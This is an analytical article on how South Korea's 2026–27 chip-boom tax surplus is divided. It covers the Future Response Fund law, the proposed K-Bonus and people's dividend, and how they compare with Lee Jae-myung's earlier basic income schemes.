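2. Schools receive 20.79 percent, or 2.08 trillion, which leaves 6 trillion.
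3. At least 30 percent of that, 1.8 trillion, goes towards repaying public bailout money, which leaves 4.2 trillion.
4. At least 30 percent of the remainder, 1.26 trillion, goes towards the national debt.

The government can then use at most 2.94 trillion won, or 29 percent of the original sum, and needs parliament to approve a supplementary budget before spending it. Internal tax made up 56.2 trillion won of the excess expected for 2026. If these rules applied to all of it, about 16.5 trillion won would be available, or 320,000 won per person.

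The government has found a way to keep much more than that. *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임용우, 2026) gives the planned division of the 56.2 trillion won. Local governments get 10.8 trillion, the percentage set by law, and 5 trillion goes to reducing bond sales. That leaves up to 40.4 trillion for the Future Response Fund, before some deductions to cover gaps in other accounts. Schools get no separate share, though they may receive one in a later settlement.

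### What the Future Response Fund is for

The Democratic Party, the government and the presidential office agreed on the fund in early July. They first presented it as funding for three "mega projects" in chips, AI data centres and robotics. The KDI magazine describes a broader plan to save revenue from the chip boom and provide steady long-term finance for young people, education, the regions and advanced industry.

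Most of its money comes from what the government calls "additional revenue", the part of next year's expected internal tax above the trend of the past ten years. The government put this at 158.5 trillion won for 2027.

The People Power Party called the new term wordplay that undermined fiscal principles, Newspim reported on 6 July. The complaint has some substance, because the choice of term affects how much of the boom's revenue goes towards the debt. The rules on repaying debt apply to money left over at the end of a year. If the government forecasts the revenue correctly and budgets it for the fund, there is no leftover money to which the rules can apply.

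Additional revenue is a better measure of a boom than excess revenue, though, because it stays high for a while even if everyone expects the boom. But it eventually shrinks if the government recalculates the trend every year, because each boom year raises the trend. After a decade of high revenue, hardly anything would count as additional.

The parties spent the autumn arguing about who would control the money. Democratic Party spokeswoman Shin Hyun-young called the fund a reservoir that would stabilise public finances, and said it could make up for a fall in revenue or repay debt (신진영, 2026, *미래대응기금 두고 여야 충돌…“재정 안정화 저수지” vs “편법 저수지*). The opposition called it a reservoir for getting round parliament.

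The government's bill would have let ministers change spending on each main item by up to 30 percent without a vote. On 24 August, opposition members of the budget committee warned that the fund could become a private purse and a "permanent supplementary budget". 박윤호 (2026) reports in *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 “국회 통제 필요”* that some Democratic Party members supported the fund but asked for stronger parliamentary control.

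이효정 reports that 125 of the 131 spending programmes proposed for the fund entered the budget bill as the ministries had requested, with more money than requested, or as additions. Budget officials normally cut requests, so the 95 percent approval rate suggests that plentiful money had made them less strict.

Local governments also complained that the fund would reduce their grants, and the opposition took up the complaint. Their usual 19.24 percent share of 158.5 trillion won would be about 30 trillion, which they could spend as they chose. By contrast, the fund's regional account will spend 9.8 trillion in 2027, on programmes in the national budget.

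### The law of 2 December

The parties reached a compromise on 2 December, the legal deadline for the 2027 budget. iNews24 reports that the Democratic Party kept the fund in exchange for giving the opposition tighter limits on it. That night parliament passed the amended bill by 158 votes to 95, with 9 abstentions, according to 이데일리's *[속보]미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026).

The law lets the government change up to 20 percent of the fund's programme spending without a vote in parliament, down from 30 percent in the draft. Twenty percent is the usual limit for state funds that run programmes. In won, the limit fell from 13.6 trillion to 7.8 trillion, partly because parliament also cut the programmes. The government may also use spare money in the fund to repay government bonds, and the limit does not apply to these repayments.

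The programmes for 2027 fall into four accounts:

| Account | Spending in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Growth industries | 13.7 trillion won |
| Regions | 9.8 trillion won |
| Education and talent | 9.0 trillion won |
| Young people | 6.4 trillion won |
| Total | 39.0 trillion won |

The youth account recognisably follows from Kim Yong-beom's promise in June of a "bold" youth programme. But the law does not appear to provide for a dividend. Press reports on the law describe programmes, savings and debt repayment, but no payment to all citizens, and the fiscal researcher Rhie Sang-min says the 2027 spending plan contains no such payment.

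The draft had included some cash for individuals. Parliament moved eleven programmes worth 6.9 trillion won out of the fund, including a basic allowance for children and grants for marriages and births. Families will still get these payments, now from the ordinary budget, but the change makes the fund look even more like an investment budget than a source of money for citizens.

### Is the fund worth 162, 201.5 or 129 trillion won?

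All three figures are correct. The first two are the sizes of the draft fund and the final fund, and the third is the part of the final fund that the government plans to keep in reserve.

| | Draft, 1 September | Final plan, 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes in 2027 | 45.4 trillion won | 39.0 trillion won |
| Reserves | 104.4 trillion won | 129.2 trillion won |
| Remainder | 12.5 trillion won | 33.3 trillion won |
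| Whole fund | 162.3 trillion won | 201.5 trillion won |

The draft consisted of the 158.5 trillion won of additional revenue and some smaller deposits. It grew by 39.2 trillion won when the government added most of the 2026 excess and parliament made its changes.

The remainder is the total minus programmes and reserves. In the draft it is 12.5 trillion won, the same amount the government had already cut from its planned borrowing for 2027, so it was probably a transfer to the ordinary budget in place of new bonds. The final remainder is harder to break down. It may include 4.1 trillion won to cover parliament's net additions to the budget and 5 trillion won to support the state housing fund, although the government may be counting either sum elsewhere.

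An earlier report, Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026), divides the draft into 53 trillion won to spend and 109 trillion won to save. It presumably includes the transfers in one of these amounts.

### Saving while in debt

South Korea is building up this reserve while its debt grows. The government expects to owe 1,509.5 trillion won in 2027, or 48 percent of GDP. Hwang Seong-hyeon, an economist at Incheon National University, calls this the fund's fundamental problem. He argues that the state should be repaying debt in a year of plentiful revenue, but is instead borrowing more while accumulating spare cash. *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"* (박광온, 2026) also quotes Kim Woo-cheol, a tax specialist at the University of Seoul, who dismisses the provision on bonds. He says that if the state borrows to build the fund and then repays bonds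 from it, it is repaying debt with borrowed money.

Kim Woo-cheol is right that this leaves the state no richer. A household that borrows 10 million won, saves it and later uses it to repay the loan ends up with what it had before, minus any difference in interest. But if the household loses its income in the meantime, it can use the savings at a time when banks may be reluctant to lend. South Korea has a good reason to want that protection, because its tax revenue depends on two chipmakers.

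Hong Woo-hyung, an economist at Dongguk University, says investing the money would amount to borrowing to buy shares. He would rather the government cut its debt and prepare for future pension costs. His objection is strongest if the fund buys South Korean shares, because they would tend to fall in a chip slump, just when the state needed the money. Norway avoids this problem by investing its oil fund entirely abroad.

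Other experts thought the compromise reasonable because it paid for changes the economy needs, gave parliament more control and kept some money for later. The final budget reduced planned borrowing by another 5 trillion won, though total spending also rose by 4.1 trillion.

### Kim Min-seok's K-Bonus

Kim Min-seok suggested a basic income from chip profits in June, when he was prime minister, and recalled the idea in a speech to parliament in September as leader of the Democratic Party. On 30 November he wrote on X that, with real incomes falling and domestic demand weak, it was time to consider a people's dividend or a K-Bonus. He gave no amount, date or list of recipients, as 파이낸셜뉴스 notes.

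He based his case on a Bank of Korea estimate that the chip boom would create 576 trillion won of extra value in 2026, with 328 trillion going to companies, 177 trillion to the government and 41 trillion to households. These shares add up to 546 trillion, so his breakdown leaves out 30 trillion. He wrote that companies should reinvest their share and the government should spend its share on people's livelihoods and future growth.

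On these figures, households get 7 percent of the gain, or 41 trillion won. An equal split would give each person about 790,000 won, but the money isn't shared equally. SK hynix's bonus pool alone could equal more than half of the household total. If the central bank's estimate includes such bonuses, most households are getting very little.

Other figures support his description of the economy. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim Bo-kyoung, 2026) reports that household income rose 0.8 percent in the year to the third quarter but fell 2.1 percent after inflation. Retail sales dropped 4.2 percent in October, the steepest monthly fall since July 2020, and youth employment had declined for 49 months in a row. The youth employment figures are stronger evidence than a single month of retail sales, because chance can't explain a four-year decline.

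Kim Yong-beom wanted a permanent rule for sharing the gains of a boom, while Kim Min-seok proposed the K-Bonus to help households in hard times, which is closer to the consumption coupons of 2025. The K-Bonus depends on the government having excess tax revenue while households are struggling, which is unusual because real incomes and tax revenue often fall together. In a chip slump, the excess might disappear just when households most needed the bonus. The government could then pay for it from the reserve, but only if it had not spent that money during the boom.

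On 1 December he softened the proposal on his party's YouTube channel. Insight's *김민석, 반도체 초과세수 국민배당 제안에 비판 쏟아지자 재반박 "국민 기여 있다"* (2026) reports that he said he had not settled on any one method and had tried out the concept of a people's dividend alongside ordinary support for living costs. But he defended its premise that the state and the public had both contributed to the chip industry's success. Kim Yong-beom had made much the same argument in May.

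### Can the government pay it without a new budget?

Kwon Chil-seung, the Democratic Party's policy chief, suggested on 3 December that the money might come from the fund. He said the government could exercise discretion over about 20 percent of it, but also hinted at a supplementary budget. Analysts applied the 20 percent to the 39 trillion won of programmes and got 7.8 trillion, or about 150,000 won for each of the country's 51.7 million people.

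Rhie Sang-min, of the Fiscal Reform Institute, replied that the government cannot use the rule this way. The rule lets ministers adjust spending on programmes that parliament has already approved, and parliament has not approved a dividend. He said the government could transfer the 129 trillion won reserve to the ordinary budget but would still need parliament's permission to spend it on something new.

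Rhie's reading fits the purpose of such a limit, because parliament's approval of the spending plan would mean little if ministers could use the rule to start any programme they liked. Even if the rule allowed a K-Bonus, taking a fifth from every account would cut 2.7 trillion won from growth industries, 2 trillion from the regions, 1.8 trillion from education and 1.3 trillion from young people. The party would be funding the 150,000 won paid to each person partly by cutting help for young people, even though their lack of jobs was one of the reasons for the payment.

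The remaining option is a supplementary budget, because the 2027 budget was almost finished when Kim Min-seok made his proposal, and adding a cash payment to it was practically impossible. Segye Ilbo suggested on 1 December that the government could in theory propose a supplementary budget in early 2027 and draw on the reserve. It would have to show that the economy met one of the legal conditions, such as recession or mass unemployment, which would be difficult with GDP growing by 3 percent. But the obstacle is more political than legal, because the 158 votes that passed the fund law would also be enough to pass a supplementary budget.

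### Debt, inflation and votes

The People Power Party immediately criticized the K-Bonus. Its leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, said people needed jobs, not dividends, and accused the ruling party of scattering money because its poll ratings had collapsed. Park Choong-kwon, by then a party spokesman, called the payment "a bill sent to future generations" and a bid for votes in the next general election.

The point about debt is fair even if the money comes from existing savings, because money paid to citizens can't be used to reduce borrowing. The debt therefore ends up higher than it would otherwise be. At 7.8 trillion won, the difference is small, about half a percent of what the state owes. A yearly payment of 1 million won to everyone would add that much every eight weeks.

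Park also argued that the payment would push up prices. The central bank had just raised its main interest rate to 3.25 percent, the third rise in six months. It wanted to slow spending, while the ruling party wanted to encourage it. The two policies conflict, but the 7.8 trillion won payment is only about 0.25 percent of GDP. If it raised spending at the rate KDI estimated for the 2020 pandemic payment, it would add 2 to 3 trillion won to demand, too little to change inflation much.

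The charge of buying votes is harder to assess. The next general election is not due until April 2028, so a payment in early 2027 would be poorly timed to win votes. But Kim Min-seok named no amount or date, and an open promise can help a party for longer than a payment people have already spent.

Jang's contrast between jobs and dividends is too simple, because a government can fund both. He could have made a better argument from the fund's own accounts, which is that the cost of paying everyone 150,000 won once could more than double the government's spending on young people from the fund for a year.

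### How much could each person get?

The answer depends mostly on whether the state spends the money or invests it and pays out only the returns.

| Source of the payment | Total | Per person | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the fund's programmes in 2027 | 7.8 trillion won | 150,000 won | Once |
| The part of the 2026 excess available to the fund | 40.4 trillion won | 780,000 won | Once |
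| The whole reserve | 129.2 trillion won | 2.5 million won | Once |
| Returns on the reserve at 3 percent after inflation | 3.9 trillion won a year | 75,000 won | Every year |
| Returns on the reserve at 4 percent after inflation | 5.2 trillion won a year | 100,000 won | Every year |

The last two rows follow a formula. A fund that holds F won, earns a return r after inflation and serves N people can pay each person r × F ÷ N a year without shrinking in real terms. The formula uses the return after inflation because a fund that paid out its full nominal return would keep the same number of won while prices rose, so each year's payment would buy less.

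A permanent dividend from the reserve would therefore pay each person 6,000 to 8,000 won a month, or 300,000 to 400,000 won a year for a family of four. One resident of a rural trial county gets that much in two to three months.

Paying each person 1 million won a year would take 51.7 trillion won annually. By the same formula, that requires a fund of about 1,300 trillion won at 4 percent, or more than 1,700 trillion at 3 percent. Even the smaller fund is more than twice the national tax revenue the government expects in 2027. Paying everyone 250,000 won a year, the amount most people got in 2025, would require a fund of 323 trillion won at 4 percent.

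These sums leave out the interest the state could save by repaying debt. Suppose it pays 3.5 percent interest on its bonds. Using the 129.2 trillion won to repay them would save 4.5 trillion won a year, or 87,000 won per person. If the state instead invested the money and earned about 6 percent a year, or 4 percent after inflation, it would make about 7.8 trillion won. That is 3.2 trillion won more than it would save by repaying debt, or about 62,000 won per person, but the state would have to accept the risk of market losses. If the investments returned less than 3.5 percent before inflation, taxpayers would have to cover the shortfall.

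The government does plan a sovereign wealth fund, which could in principle pay citizens in this way. But under the growth strategy that the KDI magazine describes, the fund is meant to invest in strategic industries and overseas supply chains. Such investments do not produce the dependable yearly income that a dividend needs, at least not at first.

The state could pay far more by handing out the revenue as it arrives. The 158.5 trillion won of additional revenue expected in 2027 would come to just over 3 million won per person, three times the yearly amount Lee promised in 2021. But these payments would lose their funding when the additional revenue stopped.

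### Would the money last?

The table uses the last boom as a test. For each year, it compares the tax revenue the government forecast in its original budget with what it collected, and shows how much each person would have received if all the excess had been paid out as a dividend.

| Year | Original forecast | Collected | Difference | Dividend per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 282.7 trillion won | 344.1 trillion won | +61.4 trillion | 1.19 million won |
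| 2022 | 343.4 trillion won | 395.9 trillion won | +52.5 trillion | 1.02 million won |
| 2023 | 400.5 trillion won | 344.1 trillion won | −56.4 trillion | Nothing |
| 2024 | 367.3 trillion won | 336.5 trillion won | −30.8 trillion | Nothing |
| 2025 | 382.4 trillion won | 373.9 trillion won | −8.5 trillion | Nothing |
| 2026 | 390.2 trillion won | 478.6 trillion won (expected) | +88.4 trillion | 1.71 million won |

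Each person would have received about 1 million won a year for two years, nothing for the next three, and then the largest payment yet. In 2025 the government lowered its forecast during the year, and tax receipts beat the lower forecast by 1.8 trillion won. Financial News' *National Tax Revenue Rose by 1.8 Trillion Won Last Year* (2026) therefore reported that the state had avoided a third shortfall in a row. Measured against the lower forecast, the 2025 dividend would have been 35,000 won per person.

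Saving the surplus from good years to cover shortfalls in bad ones would have made the payments steadier but much smaller. From 2021 to 2025, the surpluses exceeded the shortfalls by only 18.2 trillion won, or about 70,000 won per person a year, before local governments, schools and creditors received their shares. Property and share prices contributed to these swings along with chips, but the new chip boom has made the state more dependent on a few companies. Corporate tax made up 23 percent of revenue in 2025 and is expected to make up 37 percent in 2027.

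If corporate tax receipts fell from their 2027 level by the same proportion as they did between 2022 and 2024, the state would lose about 85 trillion won a year, more than half of its additional revenue.

The National Assembly Budget Office, which advises parliament, expects a deeper fall. In its forecast, reported by 임용우, internal tax exceeds the ten-year trend by 167.8 trillion won in 2027 and exceeds it again in 2028, but not in 2029 or 2030. This forecast could be too low or too high, since forecasters overestimated revenue in 2023 and 2024 and then underestimated the latest boom by a wide margin.

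Some critics had warned that the fund could run out in four to five years. Financial News' *Expansionary Fiscal Policy for 1–2 Years, Then a Gradual Slowdown* (2026) reports that the government and the ruling party rejected this in September, saying they would spend freely for one or two years and then slow down. Slowing down will be difficult because many of the new commitments recur every year. Parliament used the fund to help pay for programs such as childcare subsidies and veterans' allowances, which families will still expect in 2029.

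If no new revenue came in and the programmes kept costing 39 trillion won a year, the reserve of 129 trillion won would last three years and four months. A yearly K-Bonus of 150,000 won would shorten that to two years and nine months, and a yearly payment of 1 million won to everyone would shorten it to about seventeen months.

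## How closely does the people's dividend match Lee's basic income?

Kim Yong-beom justified the people's dividend much as Lee had justified his basic income, by arguing that the public has a claim on part of the country's wealth. The designs differ much more. Lee's schemes each had an amount, a timetable and a defined group of recipients, while Kim's proposal had none of these and depended on a tax surplus. Lee defended Kim's post and later spoke in similar terms, but nothing published so far shows that he commissioned it.

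### The features compared

| | People's dividend, May 2026 | Seongnam and Gyeonggi youth payments | Lee's 2021 pledge | Rural trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | "All citizens" in principle, particular groups in Kim's list | Residents aged 24 | Everyone, with more for ages 19 to 29 | Everyone living in a participating county |
| Form | Undecided | Local currency | Local currency | Local currency |
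| Regularity | Undecided | Quarterly for a year | Rising to at least four payments a year | Monthly for two years |
| Conditions | None stated | Age and length of residence | None | Residence |
| Source of money | Excess tax revenue | Local budgets | Budget savings and fewer tax breaks, then land and carbon taxes | National, provincial and county budgets |
| Justification | The whole nation built the industrial base | Help for young people and local shops | Higher consumption, and common ownership of land and the environment | Keeping rural counties alive |
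| Legal status | A Facebook post | Local ordinances | A campaign promise | A trial in the yearly budget |

Kim's idea does not involve cash payments, and neither did any of Lee's schemes. The source of the money matters more, because a payment can only be as regular as its funding. A land tax raises money in both chip slumps and booms, whereas there was no excess tax revenue from 2023 to 2025, measured against the original budgets.

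The contrast is less sharp for the first stage of Lee's pledge, because the savings he counted on included ordinary growth in revenue. But Lee promised people an amount and then had to find the money, though he was vague about where. Kim would only distribute a surplus, so he would owe nobody anything if there wasn't one.

Kim Joseol (2023), reviewing a Korean book on introducing a basic income, defines it as cash the state pays to individuals to secure their livelihood, with citizenship as the only condition. None of the four meets that definition. Lee's pledge comes closest, but it would have paid too little to live on, and in vouchers rather than cash. The people's dividend cannot be classified until someone decides what it would pay.

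### The argument from common wealth

Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, gave the classic argument for paying everyone a share of common wealth in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody made the earth, so in its natural state it belonged to everyone.
2. Farmers improved the land, and the value of their improvements is theirs.
3. Because nobody can separate the improvements from the ground, farmers came to own both, and everyone else lost their share of the ground.
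4. Landowners therefore owe the community a rent for the ground.

If a field is worth 100 pounds, for example, and drains and fences account for 40 of that, the public has a claim on the other 60. Paine proposed to collect the rent through a tax on inheritances. Everyone would receive 15 pounds at 21, and 10 pounds a year from 50. He included the rich because he saw the money as compensation for lost property, not as charity.

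A company pays its shareholders whether or not they are poor, and it doesn't require them to look for work. If citizens are co-owners, the state should treat them the same way. The argument therefore supports paying everyone and requiring nothing in return, the two features of basic income that people find hardest to accept.

This argument is central to the Korean basic-income movement. Its main organisation, the Basic Income Korean Network, defines a basic income as each person's share of a common wealth to which everyone has a right. Supporters have also widened what counts as common wealth. Lee's adviser Gangsoo Jun included knowledge in 2017. In 2020 So Byung-hoon, a Democratic Party lawmaker, was preparing a basic-income bill based on "shared assets", with data-use fees as a source of funding. He wanted to keep the funds in a special account outside the general budget, according to Park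 Cheol-eung of The Asia Business Daily.

Lee used the same reasoning in his 2021 pledge. In a passage that Yang quotes, he wrote that a few people were monopolising the profits from land speculation and carbon emissions, and that taxing both would help by "making the sovereign [the people] the actual owner of the commons". The "sunlight and wind pension" he later proposed fits this reasoning even more closely. Yang describes it as a payment of 150,000 to 200,000 won a month to rural residents from publicly owned solar and wind projects.

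Kim's reasoning was slightly different. He wrote that the population had built the industrial base, not that it owned a resource. Common ownership would better support a return to "all citizens", because a newborn has contributed nothing to the chip industry but has as good a claim to common land as anyone else.

### Does the argument apply to chip profits?

Sharing the income from land is easy to justify because no owner produced the land. The economist Henry George wanted the state to tax land value and stop taxing wages and business, so his position gives little support to claims on a manufacturer's profit.

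Dziedzicki (2026), a modern follower of George, agrees in *What Would Henry George Say?* that Kim's dividend would reduce inequality but suggests that South Korea go further and tax land, especially the land under factories that make equipment for AI. This fits George's principle, but it would raise little from chipmakers, because the chip boom has produced enormous profits from small plots of land. If a company's land were worth 10 trillion won, a 1 percent tax would bring in 100 billion won. Corporate tax on a taxable profit of 100 trillion won brings in 250 times as much.

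Later in the same pamphlet, Paine extended his reasoning from land to personal property. He argued that nobody could acquire such property without the help of society, so people who had accumulated it owed part of it back. Herbert Simon, an American economist and AI pioneer, made a similar argument in 2000. He compared incomes in rich and poor countries and concluded that shared knowledge and institutions produce about 90 percent of income in the rich ones. On this view, Samsung owes most of its profit to being in South Korea, since its engineers could not have built the same company in a country without good universities or reliable electricity.

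But the same is true of a shipyard, a bakery or a pop group. Simon's argument, which he used to defend a flat tax on all incomes, supports taxing income in general. It gives no reason to single out chipmakers, which already pay corporate tax like other companies. If 25 percent is a fair return for what society provided, the public has had its share and only has to decide how to spend it. If that is too little, the remedy is a higher tax, which Kim said he didn't want. Even a convincing claim to the money would not show that citizens should receive it individually, because the government could also return it to them by funding a hospital.

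Part of the profit resembles income from land. Economists use "rent" to mean income beyond what was needed to get something produced. All income from bare land is rent because the land would exist anyway. Suppose a memory module costs 40,000 won to make, including a normal return on the factory, and sells for 100,000 won during a shortage. The company would have made it for 40,000 won, so the other 60,000 won looks like rent.

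A company deciding whether to build a factory, however, needs years of shortage to make up for years like 2023, and the hope of high profits is one reason to invest. A tax on the 60,000 won would not reduce this year's output but could discourage the next factory. A land tax has no such effect. The analogy with land is therefore a weak argument for a windfall tax, though this doesn't count against a dividend funded by taxes that companies already pay.

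Public investment is a more ordinary basis for a claim. Investors expect a return, and the South Korean state has supported chipmakers for decades. But investors agree on their share beforehand, whereas the state gave most of its help in the hope of exports, jobs and tax revenue. Chipmakers can fairly reply that they have delivered all three. Lee's idea of a public stake in a Korean Nvidia would avoid this dispute because the state would receive shares when it invested.

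The data argument is more recent. In the Taipei Times (2026), Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke accepts that private technology companies are not like oil fields. But she points out that AI developers built their models from the data and creative work of billions of people, often without permission or payment, so she thinks those people's claim to a share is harder to dismiss. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that could pay citizens directly.

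Thorbecke makes a good point about OpenAI, but it applies poorly to Samsung and SK hynix. They sell memory to the companies that trained those models, so their debt to the world's writers and artists is indirect at best. Most of the billions of people who supplied the data live outside South Korea, so the claim would not belong to South Koreans alone. The data tax that Lee suggested in 2021 follows from this argument much more directly than a dividend from chip revenue does.

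### What links Kim's idea to Lee?

The most obvious link is the word "dividend," which Lee had used since 2015. Alaska had used it for decades before that, so the word suggests at most that Kim knew how it would sound to Lee's supporters.

Kim's inclusion of a basic income for farming and fishing communities, which Lee had campaigned for in 2025, is a more specific match. However, it was only one of five possible uses, and an official looking for ways to spend money would naturally think of a programme that was already running.

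Lee had also connected AI with basic income well before Kim did. At a party rally in August 2024, he said that AI robots would replace human workers, so productivity would rise without limit while people lost their jobs and incomes. The Asia Business Daily reports that he proposed a basic income in local currency as part of the answer, with larger payments for people living further from Seoul. In 2026 Kim expressed a similar worry that the country could grow rich while many people missed out.

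After the post, Lee corrected the false reports about it but did not say whether he liked the idea. In the English translation published by The Asia Business Daily as *President Lee* (2026), Lee writes that Kim had said "the government is reviewing a plan" to distribute the revenue, which would contradict his office's denial the day before. Korean often omits the subject of a verb, so the translator may have added "the government". This one translated clause is not enough to establish that there was a review.

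Lee's remarks in June are better evidence that he shared Kim's concern. On 8 June, while urging caution, he said that South Korea could not pretend not to notice excess profits. According to the news site Pressian, he also mentioned Silicon Valley's support for basic income. Two days later The Economist published his comment about a mechanism like basic income. Pressian interpreted his office's explanation of that comment as an attempt to stop speculation that he was about to design a basic income funded by company profits. Lee's remarks came a month after Kim's post, so Kim may have influenced him, or both may have been reacting to the same record profits.

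Journalists often linked the dividend to Lee's basic income. The Asia Business Daily wrote that Kim's post fitted Lee's long-standing vision of an "AI Basic Society (Basic Income)". The brackets equate the two, but the government's plan for an AI basic society consists of services and includes no regular payment. Semafor picked the rural basic income and the money for young people's businesses out of Kim's list. Financial News' *Jang Dong-hyuk* (2026) calls the plan a "Universal Basic Dividend". These reports show how readily people associated the proposal with Lee, which isn't surprising after his ten years of campaigning, but they contain no evidence of how Kim arrived at it.

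### What speaks against continuity?

The presidential office disowned the post on 12 May. Two days later Kang Jun-hyun, the Democratic Party's chief spokesperson, also said that Kim was only sharing a personal view, as Financial News' *Ruling Party Says, "It Makes No Sense* (2026) reports. Neither statement is much evidence of what Lee thought. Whether or not he liked the idea, a government three weeks from local elections would disown it when Bloomberg had just linked it to a fall in share prices.

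The opposition drew the opposite conclusion with no better evidence. Jang Dong-hyuk said on 14 May that the dividend "truly reflects Lee Jaemyung's intentions", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jang Donghyuk*. He was campaigning against Lee's party at the time and had a strong incentive to link the president to an unpopular proposal. No public evidence shows that Lee asked for the post, read it in advance, approved it or objected to it.

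Later statements by Lee's ministers are more informative. *In the Age of AI, Who Owns the 'Excess'?*, a June editor's column in the Asia Business Daily, lists their ideas. Finance minister Koo Yun-cheol wanted to put surplus tax revenue from chips into a sovereign wealth fund to save it for future generations. Budget minister Park Hong-keun wanted to use the extra revenue to stimulate growth. The labour minister proposed his solidarity wage, and the industry minister wanted companies to reinvest their profits. None of the four suggested paying every citizen. If Lee had adopted the dividend as government policy, at least one of them would probably have supported it.

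Lee's behaviour had also changed. In the pledge text that Koo reproduces, he recalls fasting for eleven days in Gwanghwamun Square in Seoul during his struggle with Park Geun-hye's government over the youth payment. In 2026, as president with a parliamentary majority and a record surplus expected, he let his office disown a dividend within a day.

Kim's reasons also differed from Lee's. In his 2021 pledge, Lee called basic income a "welfare-economic policy" that would both reduce inequality and revive the economy. Kim's post was mostly about industrial strategy, and he wanted to share the gains because the market would concentrate them, not to boost consumer spending.

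On this point, Kim is closer to Lee as president than to Lee in 2021, because by 2025 Lee was also putting growth first. Fourteen months before Kim's post, Lee had combined industrial policy with a public share in the proceeds in his remark about a Korean Nvidia. He was not describing a basic income, but the remark is the closest precedent in his record for Kim's proposal. Lee imagined the public getting its share by owning part of the company, while Kim relied on taxes.

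### How advocates and sceptics responded

The basic-income movement already regarded Lee as an ally. BIEN (2025) calls him an "ardent supporter" and says that the Korean network had worked closely with him since his time as mayor. In October 2025 the chairman of BIEN, Sarath Davala, told a forum at the National Assembly that South Korea was a "hot spot" for basic income. Six months after Lee's campaign confirmed that he was dropping his basic-income pledge, BIEN's *Why South Korea became a hot spot for basic income* (2025) still described him as a "pro-UBI [universal basic income] president", so the movement's confidence in him is not reliable evidence of what his government intended.

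The Basic Income Party, a small party with a seat in parliament, endorsed Lee in 2025 instead of running its own candidate. Its response to Kim's post is hard to establish because the main press accounts of the dispute concentrate on the two large parties. Its programme went much further than his. When it began in 2020, the party demanded 600,000 won a month for everyone, which would cost about 372 trillion won a year at today's population. That is more than all the national tax the state collected in 2024, so no plausible share of a surplus could pay for it.

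In June, while the government was considering what to do with the excess revenue, 이데일리 reported a proposal to apply Kim's principle by putting the money into a "dividend-type sovereign wealth fund" that would pay citizens. Kim's post had not included a payment to individuals or a way to continue one after the surplus ended. The fund would provide both, making it much closer to Lee's basic income, although a fund the size of the one parliament later created could pay each person only a few thousand won a month.

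Sceptics cared more about whether the government's explanation changed anything than about whether the idea was Lee's. In *'Distribution at All Costs' Has No Future*, a column in Financial News, Kim Gyuseong (2026) argued that the core of the proposal was still the social sharing of corporate profits, even if the money came from excess tax revenue. This fairly describes Kim Yong-beom's reasoning, but not its effect on companies. On 14 May, Jang objected that the state should pay off its debt first, whether the money was excess profit or excess tax revenue.

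The K-Bonus revived the complaint in December. Segye Ilbo recalled the trouble Kim Yong-beom had caused about six months earlier and saw the party leader's proposal as another symptom of a chronic "fiscal addiction". The comparison is reasonable with regard to the source of the money. But Kim had asked for rules because he thought the government had spent its last surplus without any, so he and the newspaper agreed more on this point than the editorial suggests.

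Young people, whom both Lee and Kim had singled out for help, disagreed about sharing AI companies' excess profits. 나 (2026), in *일자리 위축" vs "양극화 해소"…'AI 이익 공유' 청년도 분분*, found that some people in their twenties and thirties hoped it would reduce inequality, while others feared it would discourage investment and leave them with fewer jobs. The article attributes the whole debate to Lee's government.
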